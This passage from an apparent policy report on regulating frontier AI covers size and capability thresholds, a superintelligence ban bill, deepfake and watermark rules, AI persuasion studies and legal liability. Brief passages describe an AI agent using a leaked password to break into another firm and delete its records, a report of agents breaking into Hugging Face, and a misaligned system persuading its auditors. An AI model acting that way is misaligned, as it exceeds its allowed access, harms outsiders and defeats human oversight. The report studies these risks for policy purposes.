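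According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), amendments to meet opponents' concerns eased the bill's revenue test for smaller firms by raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has since reintroduced audits. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

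Using revenue to measure a developer's size creates a gap that matters for AGI in particular. A laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on building superintelligence while selling nothing. It would have no revenue, so it would not count as a large frontier developer or need a safety framework. It also would not have to publish a transparency report, because it would not release a model. It would have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it would have fewer duties to the public than a company with a popular chatbot.

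The laws also exempt some models from companies they cover, because the framework and release reports are required only for frontier models. If a large developer builds its most capable system with less than 10^26 operations, that system is exempt from these requirements, even if an older, weaker model from the same company is not.

### Why compute is a weak sign of nearness to AGI

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Anyone who judged progress towards AGI by training compute would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's newer model was further from AGI.

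Compute was a better guide while progress came mainly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Companies that wanted a better model bought more chips and data, and they could use "scaling laws" to predict roughly how much better it would be. Caputo (2025) notes that governments could follow those purchases, anticipate the next advance and aim their rules at the few companies making it. He argues that this period is ending, and that rules which assume it are losing their basis.

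Developers can improve a model without more pretraining by using reinforcement learning afterward or by increasing inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1 as an example. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Within months, o3-mini, also a small model, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

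A model with *N* parameters uses about 2 × *N* operations to produce a token, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as much compute and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute and legal status stay the same. A developer can also run hundreds of small models as a team of agents, and a test applied to each model separately will put the whole team in the lower tier.

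In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the state removed that provision in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording.

How to count training computation is also disputed. The state laws include reinforcement learning, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other questions. It is unclear whether to count the computation used to generate training data with another model, or how to treat training runs that fail and restart. A future model might also keep learning after its release, so its training would never formally end. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out discarded branches and repeated computation would let developers keep large parts of their work from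 oversight.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case involves recursive self-improvement. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to build a stronger successor that stays below the threshold. The law would not cover the successor, even though it came from the process that most worries people who expect superintelligence. A rule could cover the successor because of its origin, but someone would have to decide how much of the discovery to credit to the model rather than the researchers.

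Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold can be useful without measuring danger. An article in Transformer, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, proposes that regulators test every model above a certain amount of compute and restrict only those that turn out to be dangerous. If the threshold rises over time, only a handful of companies would have to comply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) also treats the threshold as a means to an end and calls for a mechanism to update it. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, because those models would only have to be evaluated. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody would test.

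A compute threshold also can't deal with the ordinary harms of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* points to harm from low-compute algorithms in schools and government. Maldonado would leave such harms to separate laws on how people use AI, which apply regardless of a model's size. The weakness of compute thresholds is therefore mainly a problem for rules meant to prepare for something like AGI.

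### Measured capability

A capability line applies stricter rules to models based on what they can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a company's network unaided. People can support such a line without believing the path claim, since a model that can do these things is dangerous whether or not it is an early form of AGI. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a capability-based definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly.

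The state laws already rely indirectly on capability tests. A large developer's framework must explain the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses those thresholds. Compute and revenue determine which companies need a framework, and each company then decides in its framework which abilities call for extra safeguards.

Using capability for the first of these decisions would create a timing problem, because testers need a model to test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A capability trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring stricter rules. The public depends heavily on developers for this knowledge, so such a law could leave everyone worse informed.

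Test results also depend on how the tester sets up the model. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 fell on either side of 80%, so a statute with a threshold of 80% would have put the same model in both tiers on the same day. A threshold for identifying systems close to AGI would probably also lie beyond the range of time horizons that METR can measure reliably. A legislature could reduce the first problem by requiring independent testers and the best available setup, but the second would remain until someone devises a test that is reliable in that range.

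The EU compares each model with its rivals instead of setting a fixed score. Maldonado approves of this because the category moves with the technology, but it measures a model's rank rather than its danger. Some model is always the most advanced, even if every model is harmless. And if the frontier moves far enough ahead, a model that can help someone build a weapon may drop out of the category even though it is as dangerous as before. A regulator can use the relative test to watch the newest systems, but needs an absolute test to stop a particular kind of harm.

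### The developer's size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build AI models instead of sorting the models themselves. In their example, the rules apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The developer's accounts and budget show whether it meets this threshold, usually before it trains the model in question. A spending test would also cover laboratories that invest huge sums but have no revenue.

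Ball and Ramakrishnan compare how the United States regulates drugs and finance. Drug regulators approve individual products, because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it is made. Financial regulators supervise whole institutions, because products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI resembles finance, because developers keep altering their models after release and users keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

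Rules for AI companies can deal with dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might also own a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has a good deal of it, which together are more dangerous than either alone.

Regulating companies also avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. The state laws require a report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model and leave each large developer to explain how it decides what is substantial. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in its systems. It would also report between those intervals whenever it made a decision likely to substantially increase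 capability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the spending among several companies. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. The state laws similarly count the revenue of a company's affiliates along with its own. Evasion would also be easy to notice because so few firms could plausibly be at the frontier.

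A more serious problem is that a test based on a developer's size could miss a dangerous developer, such as a small team with a clever method. After vetoing the 2024 bill SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report cautions against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as the number of employees, because they "may inadvertently ignore key players", and suggests that training compute may be the most attractive option. The Institute for Law & AI also prefers compute for now, combined with other measures.

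The strength of this objection depends on which measure of size the law uses. The number of employees is a poor measure of a developer's AI work, but annual spending on AI research is much closer to what a regulator wants to know. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs start-ups, argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that training costs may fail to separate small developers from large ones. A revenue threshold does exempt a start-up that has raised a lot of money and sold little. But it also exempts the secretive laboratory in the earlier example, and a legislature worried about AGI should regard that harm as greater than the benefit to start-ups.

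Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, rules for the largest companies won't be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer. They still want those rules because the leading companies would have the newest systems, whose risks are the least understood. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they also recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

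A spending threshold works best if AGI comes from continued development of today's models, because that work would probably happen inside the few companies that can afford it. If AGI comes from an unexpected idea in a small laboratory, both the spending threshold and the compute threshold will miss it until the laboratory grows. The proposal also relies on a loose description of AGI. Its sample wording covers research that aims at a model with reasoning abilities comparable to or beyond "typical human cognition". This is easier to apply than a test of whether a system has reached human level, since a regulator can look at what a company tells its investors. But a company could describe the same work more modestly, so the law would have to judge the aim by what the company builds.

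According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is actively considering a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI. In the proposal Lawfare describes, the organisation's rules would bind all frontier AI developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to federal court. The organisation would still need to decide which developers are members.

### A statutory definition of superintelligence

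Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493) on 3 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

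Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they sponsor, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system need only meet one. The first definition covers a system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

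The first definition uses the word "match", so it covers AGI as well as superintelligence in the usual sense. It may cover even more, since "a broad range" of tasks need not be most of them. The summary also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert, and today's models arguably already match ordinary people across a broad range of written tasks. Under this definition, a court might have to settle the disagreement between OpenAI and ARC Prize over whether Astra is AGI. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

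Penalties this severe require a much clearer threshold than a duty to publish a report does. If California wrongly puts a harmless model in its stricter tier, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but people may go to prison if a federal court wrongly classifies one as a superintelligence. If the threshold were unclear, developers would stay well below it. The sponsors might welcome that, but developers might also stop publishing evidence of what their models can do.

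The definition that refers to disempowerment is closer to the danger the sponsors fear, and it doesn't depend on how humanlike a system is. But nobody can safely test a system's overall ability to disempower people. Evaluators would have to infer it from component skills such as hacking, deception and long-term planning, and they could disagree about how strongly those skills indicate it.

Both definitions describe a finished system, but the bill prohibits developing one, so a company would have to recognise a superintelligence before completing it. The sponsors partly address this by having the new agency monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of any it finds. In practice, the ban would depend on capability tests, and the definition would describe what the agency is ultimately looking for.

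Another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines "advanced" systems and superintelligence separately. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill classes a system as "advanced" if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, while its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. A system that only matches human performance could therefore count as superintelligence under the Sanders and Casar bill but not under S. 2938.

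A definition of AGI does have one advantage over compute and spending thresholds, because it doesn't depend on how AGI is developed. If a small company built AGI with an entirely new technology, a statute based on 10^26 operations might not apply, but one that described AGI's abilities would. A definition is therefore useful as a backstop, provided that regulators use something easier to measure to decide where to look first.

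### Who can move the line

Any number in a statute will become outdated, so it matters who can change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, and Maldonado notes that the Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress. An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. The legislature replaced that power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

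The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on these criteria, as do revenue and spending where companies publish audited accounts. Capability tests do less well, but the department must also make sure that the definitions keep up with the technology.

Letting only legislators change the threshold prevents an agency from quietly extending strict rules to much of the industry, but it is slow. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between one annual report and the next, and the legislature then needs time to pass a bill. A legislature that expects slow progress can accept that delay. One that takes the faster forecasts seriously could let the agency adjust the threshold within statutory limits, while still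 deciding for itself what companies above the threshold must do.

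## Misinformation and synthetic media rules

Unlike laws on frontier models, rules on synthetic media mostly apply regardless of what an AI system can do or what it cost to build. A fake recording of a candidate does the same damage whether it comes from a free phone app or the most capable model on the market. Governments try to limit that damage by requiring marks that show where content came from, banning particular kinds of content, and imposing duties on the platforms that carry it.

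### Labels and watermarks

A company can attach provenance metadata to a file, recording the tool that made it and any later edits. Software can read this record easily, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A company can also embed a watermark in the content itself, a pattern that people don't notice but a detector can find.

Text is harder to watermark than images because there are no pixels to adjust slightly. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the model uses the preceding token to divide its vocabulary, apparently at random, into favoured tokens and the rest. It then leans towards the favoured ones. A detector that knows the rule repeats the division and counts. If a passage has *T* tokens, *g* of them favoured, and the favoured share of the vocabulary is γ, then

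*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With half the vocabulary favoured, 200 tokens of ordinary text should include about 100 favoured ones. A count of 140 gives a *z* of about 5.7, which would almost never happen by luck. But paraphrasing replaces the tokens and weakens the signal, short messages contain too few tokens to test, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

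The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video even when they had made the material themselves, Ahmed reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil an obviously satirical or artistic work. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People must also be able to know when they are talking to a chatbot.

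These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in late July, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for complying. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

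China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, place more of the responsibility on platforms. Providers must add visible labels to content that could mislead people, and metadata that identifies its source. Platforms must check uploads for that metadata. They label a file as AI-generated if they find the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares that it is, and as suspected if they only detect traces of generation. The rules also forbid people to remove or forge the marks.

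The Chinese approach deals better with users who don't cooperate, because someone checks for marks after the content leaves the tool. It still can't do much about content that was never marked. Under both systems, honest advertisers will comply but fraudsters will look for tools that don't add labels, so a label is most useful as evidence that content is synthetic, and the lack of one proves very little.

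### Why courts rejected California's bans

The United States has no federal law on AI in political advertising. By June 2026 more than 30 states had their own rules, most commonly a required disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). California went further than most with three laws passed in 2024, which National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) describes. AB 2355 requires political committees to put a disclaimer on ads with AI-generated content. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI election content, and let almost anyone who received it sue. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such content around elections.

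Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and other plaintiffs including the satirical site The Babylon Bee challenged the last two. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez (2025) ruled in *Kohls v. Bonta* that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. The law applied to false portrayals likely to harm a candidate but not to flattering ones, so it discriminated by viewpoint as well as subject. American courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it.

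Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports, but he did not accept that California had chosen the least restrictive means. He thought the state could have relied on fact-checking and counter-speech, in which people answer false speech with more speech. He also objected that the law let people sue without having suffered an injury, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers.

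According to an earlier order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, California had argued that the law restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, and that it protected parody. But it protected parody only if the video carried a label at least as large as any other text in it. Mendez concluded that the law both censored speech and compelled it. A badly designed labeling requirement can therefore fail in court for much the same reason as a ban.

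The US District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked AB 2655 on different grounds. Its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Goldman had predicted this result in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law* (2024). California's appeal was still pending in July 2026. Congress could change Section 230 with an ordinary law, so duties for platforms remain viable in the United States, unlike broad bans on political deepfakes.

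National Law Review recommends Arizona's approach instead. During the 90 days before an election, creators of deceptive deepfakes of candidates must disclose that the content is AI-generated. Fines start at $10 a day, and satire is exempt. A separate law lets an impersonated candidate sue the publisher. These rules are more likely to survive in court because they burden less speech, but the lighter burden may also make them a weak deterrent, since a campaign that spends millions on an ad will hardly notice the fine.

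Bans are easier to defend outside politics. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Such images harm identifiable people, and counter-speech does not remedy that harm.

### What happened in the elections of 2024 and 2026

Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around major elections in 2024, though many people had expected a flood of deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI collected by Wired and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. These findings are weak evidence about later models, since video tools have improved greatly since then.

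The US midterms of November 2026 were a larger test. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found nearly 300 ads made at least partly with AI and more than $187 million spent on showing them, up from about $50,000 in all of 2024. One ad maker said a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

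Only 27% of the 220 ads that the project had identified by 11 October carried an AI disclaimer, and some of the labels were easy to miss. One video attributed invented remarks to James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, and showed its label for three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*. A rule that requires a label but doesn't specify its size or duration probably achieves little, although *Kohls v. Bonta* limits how large a label a state can require.

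More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Talarico won, and so did Michigan's Abdul El-Sayed, whom one ad showed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists told NPR they thought the ads had not moved voters, partly because so many were absurd.

That is a judgement by people in the business, and nobody has yet measured the effect. The election was a Democratic landslide, which many polls had predicted, and most of the AI ads came from the losing side. The result would look much the same whether the ads gained their sponsors a point or two or cost them votes. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) reports a New York University study suggesting that such ads work better for mobilising supporters and raising money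 than for changing votes. If so, election results are the wrong measure of their effect.

Foreign campaigns seem to have had trouble finding an audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* cites the analysis firm Graphika, which found that three China-linked networks on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, produced more than 150,000 posts aimed at the United States, Israel and France. Experts told CNA that some operations may still be undiscovered, and that researchers depend on the platforms for data.

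### Whether demand limits misinformation

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, a 2023 article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that a larger supply of fakes might not matter much. They considered three fears, that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. They argued that misinformation is already plentiful but most people see little of it, because a small minority with strong political commitments seeks out most of what circulates and already has all it wants. They thought more realistic fakes would add little, since an old photograph with a false caption is enough to mislead people. They also found little evidence that personalised messages persuade much better than general ones.

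The failure of the foreign networks in 2026 fits this account well. Paid ads are a poorer test of it, because advertisers pay to reach viewers and don't need them to seek the ads out. If the ads did fail, a more likely reason is that political advertising of any kind rarely changes many votes.

One reply is that AI can help falsehoods reach people who never looked for them. OpenAI found that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories for small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. When an editor doesn't notice, people who read a local newspaper for news get propaganda. Most of the articles concerned US-Iran relations, not the midterms, so they don't show that an election was at risk, but they do show a way around the limit that Simon, Altay and Mercier describe.

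Low demand for misinformation doesn't protect people from chatbot errors, because people who ask a chatbot where or when to vote want the truth and can still get a wrong answer. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which accuracy on most questions about voting logistics and eligibility was 92% to 95%, with lower accuracy for questions in Spanish. Few people were exposed to these errors in 2026, when 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about the election, but exposure could rise quickly as habits change.

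Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, worries more about how fakes affect trust than how they affect votes. He told CNA that fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake, and that election results can't show a gradual loss of confidence in institutions. This harm requires only that people know convincing fakes exist. Labels may help honest publishers if readers learn to look for provenance records on genuine recordings, but warnings about deepfakes could increase distrust.

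### When AI argues better than people

All the rules described so far address deception about where content came from. A viewer who learns that a video is fake can disregard it. But an AI system can also change someone's mind with an ordinary argument, and there may then be nothing fake to label.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how persuasive AI has become. They ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Participants didn't know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

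The human opponents were well prepared. The "selected laypeople" were the best of 1,154 contestants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters included four world champions, chose the policies in advance, and were paid for about eight hours of research. Forty-three of them returned after training with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The top four in each of these groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

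| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

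The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote messages of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (*R*² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

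However, when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect, and so had the effects of both on donations. The participants had also agreed to a long paid conversation with a stranger, which a campaign can't easily arrange. Friends, doctors or politicians whom people already trust might do better than debaters, and so might anyone speaking face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness, which is close to what Simon, Altay and Mercier argued.

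Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Their own experiments don't test this, since participants never learned who they were talking to. Even so, the EU's rule that people must be able to know when they are talking to a machine may respect their autonomy but do little to protect them from persuasion.

The experiments used models already on the market, so AI reached this level before anyone agreed that it had reached AGI. It is also unclear whether smarter models will be much more persuasive. In an earlier study (Science, 2025), Hackenburg's group found that special training and prompting increased persuasiveness more than model size did. If volume explains the advantage, a more capable model might add little in a single conversation. Agents approaching AGI would add the ability to find people, hold millions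 of conversations over months and plan them towards a goal, and no experiment has measured that.

### Persuasion in frontier safety rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existed before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

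The decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found gives this decision some support, because a harm that builds slowly and fades leaves time to respond. But voters can't change their votes a month later, when the effect has worn off. Persuasion also no longer looks hard to measure, and limits on campaigning address only customers who misuse a model. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that a misaligned system could persuade its auditors. That danger belongs in a framework for severe risks even if election propaganda doesn't.

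The EU took the opposite course. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from its code on marking, lists harmful manipulation among the four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, and it gives particular weight to long conversations in which people can't detect the influence. This definition covers much of what Hackenburg and colleagues studied, and it would also cover manipulation of auditors if their decisions count as high-stakes. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have no similar provision, because they define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries or property damage.

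### What a shorter path to AGI would change

Someone who expects AGI soon might give misinformation a lower priority, since its measured effects on elections are small and the effort could go into preventing irreversible disasters. OpenAI's 2023 proposal already recommended that an international agency let individual countries decide what AI may say. But moving misinformation out of frontier policy doesn't justify dropping the ordinary rules. Election officials and consumer agencies handle most of these rules and have no part in testing frontier models, so repealing Arizona's disclosure law, for example, would not free up experts on biological weapons.

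The same forecast can also make misinformation more important. If AGI is near, voters and officials will soon have to decide whether to slow its development, who may control it and how to share the gains. AI companies have a large stake in those decisions and would own the most persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if everyone had equal access to the models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models promote. Companies could do this without spreading any false statements, so fact-checkers couldn't catch it.

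It also weakens the reasoning in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Mendez treated counter-speech as an adequate answer to deepfakes, but counter-speech works only if the other side can make itself heard. It may be able to do so by using AI too, but only if the companies allow it and it can afford to. Governments should still be slow to act on this worry, because an official with power over what AI may argue about AI policy would be at least as dangerous to public debate as a company with the same power.

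A third answer is to leave the rules as they are because the harm is the same. Wang and Barocas come close to this position when they recommend that regulators target uses and impacts instead of a system's technical properties. A candidate whose face appears in a fabricated confession suffers the same harm whether a phone app or a superintelligence produced it, so a law that protects her needs no revision when models improve.

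This seems right for fakes but is less convincing for conversation, because the harm may differ when one operator can talk to millions of people at once, or when the person being persuaded is responsible for deciding whether the system is safe. Labels can't address either case, and American courts would strike down bans on persuasive speech, as they should. The experiments point towards testing. Developers could measure how far a new model shifts opinions and how accurate its claims are when someone instructs it to persuade, then publish the results, as they do for tests of cyberattack capabilities. Limits on the length and speed of automated political messages would more directly address the apparent source of the persuasive advantage, but they would also make the systems worse at explaining anything, and a court would probably ask why the state had not tried something milder first.

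## Liability for harm

Limits on automated messages would require legislators to guess which precaution works, whereas liability leaves that choice to companies. A court orders whoever caused a harm to pay for it, and the prospect of paying gives everyone else a reason to be careful. People with very different views of AI find this attractive. According to the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai's article *深刻さを増すハッキング…AIの暴走で急浮上するオープンAIやアンソロピックの"法的責任"*, supporters of holding AI companies legally responsible include Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, the White House adviser David Sacks, and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden.

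### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a retailer buys an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent gets stuck on a task, finds a leaked password, uses it to enter a delivery company's systems and deletes the company's order records. The delivery company has no contract with the retailer or the agent's developer.

It can't sue the agent, because no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. The two companies can't simply blame the agent either. A California law, AB 316, limits that defence, according to Scarcella and Merken's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024, when Air Canada tried to disown a wrong answer from its chatbot.

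The most familiar claim is negligence. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) lists its usual elements: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The delivery company would have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to a stranger. It would also have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, such as stopping the agent from using passwords nobody gave it, and show that this would have prevented the damage. Most of the evidence is in the developer's files. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and they have not settled whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

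Product liability concerns the product sold, not how careful the seller was. The delivery company would have to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective when the developer sold it, and that the defect caused the damage. In practice, product liability can differ little from negligence, because many American courts ask the victim of a bad design to describe a reasonable alternative. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a system that keeps learning after release has no fixed design for a court to examine.

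Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, it doesn't matter how careful the developer was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting. The delivery company would only have to prove that the activity is abnormally dangerous and that the damage came from the danger that makes it so. Weil thinks developing frontier AI belongs in this category too. But American courts have kept the category small, and an agent that deletes order records would be a weak first case.

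Two other routes to liability fit AI badly. Employers are liable for torts, or civil wrongs, that their staff commit at work, even if the employer wasn't careless. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* observes that an AI agent can't commit a tort unless the law gives it duties to breach. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, anyone who loses at least $5,000 to a hacker can sue. However, the act generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's counterpart of that act. OpenAI is contesting the suit, and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development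 and held back a model that didn't meet its standards.

### Harms that courts handle well

Ordinary liability works best when harms are small enough for the defendant to pay, common enough for an insurer to price and easy to trace. Suppose that 10,000 businesses use the maintenance agent and that ten accidents a year among them each cost an outsider $200,000, or $2 million in total. A check on stolen passwords would cost the developer $500,000 a year and prevent half the damage. If the developer has to pay for the damage, it will spend the $500,000 to save $1 million, even if legislators don't know what the check is. An insurer can use last year's claims to set a premium and charge less to developers that have the check.

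If AI is a normal technology, these are the harms one would mostly expect. Sponsors of liability bills often describe AI that way. When Senator Josh Hawley introduced one such bill in September 2025, he compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

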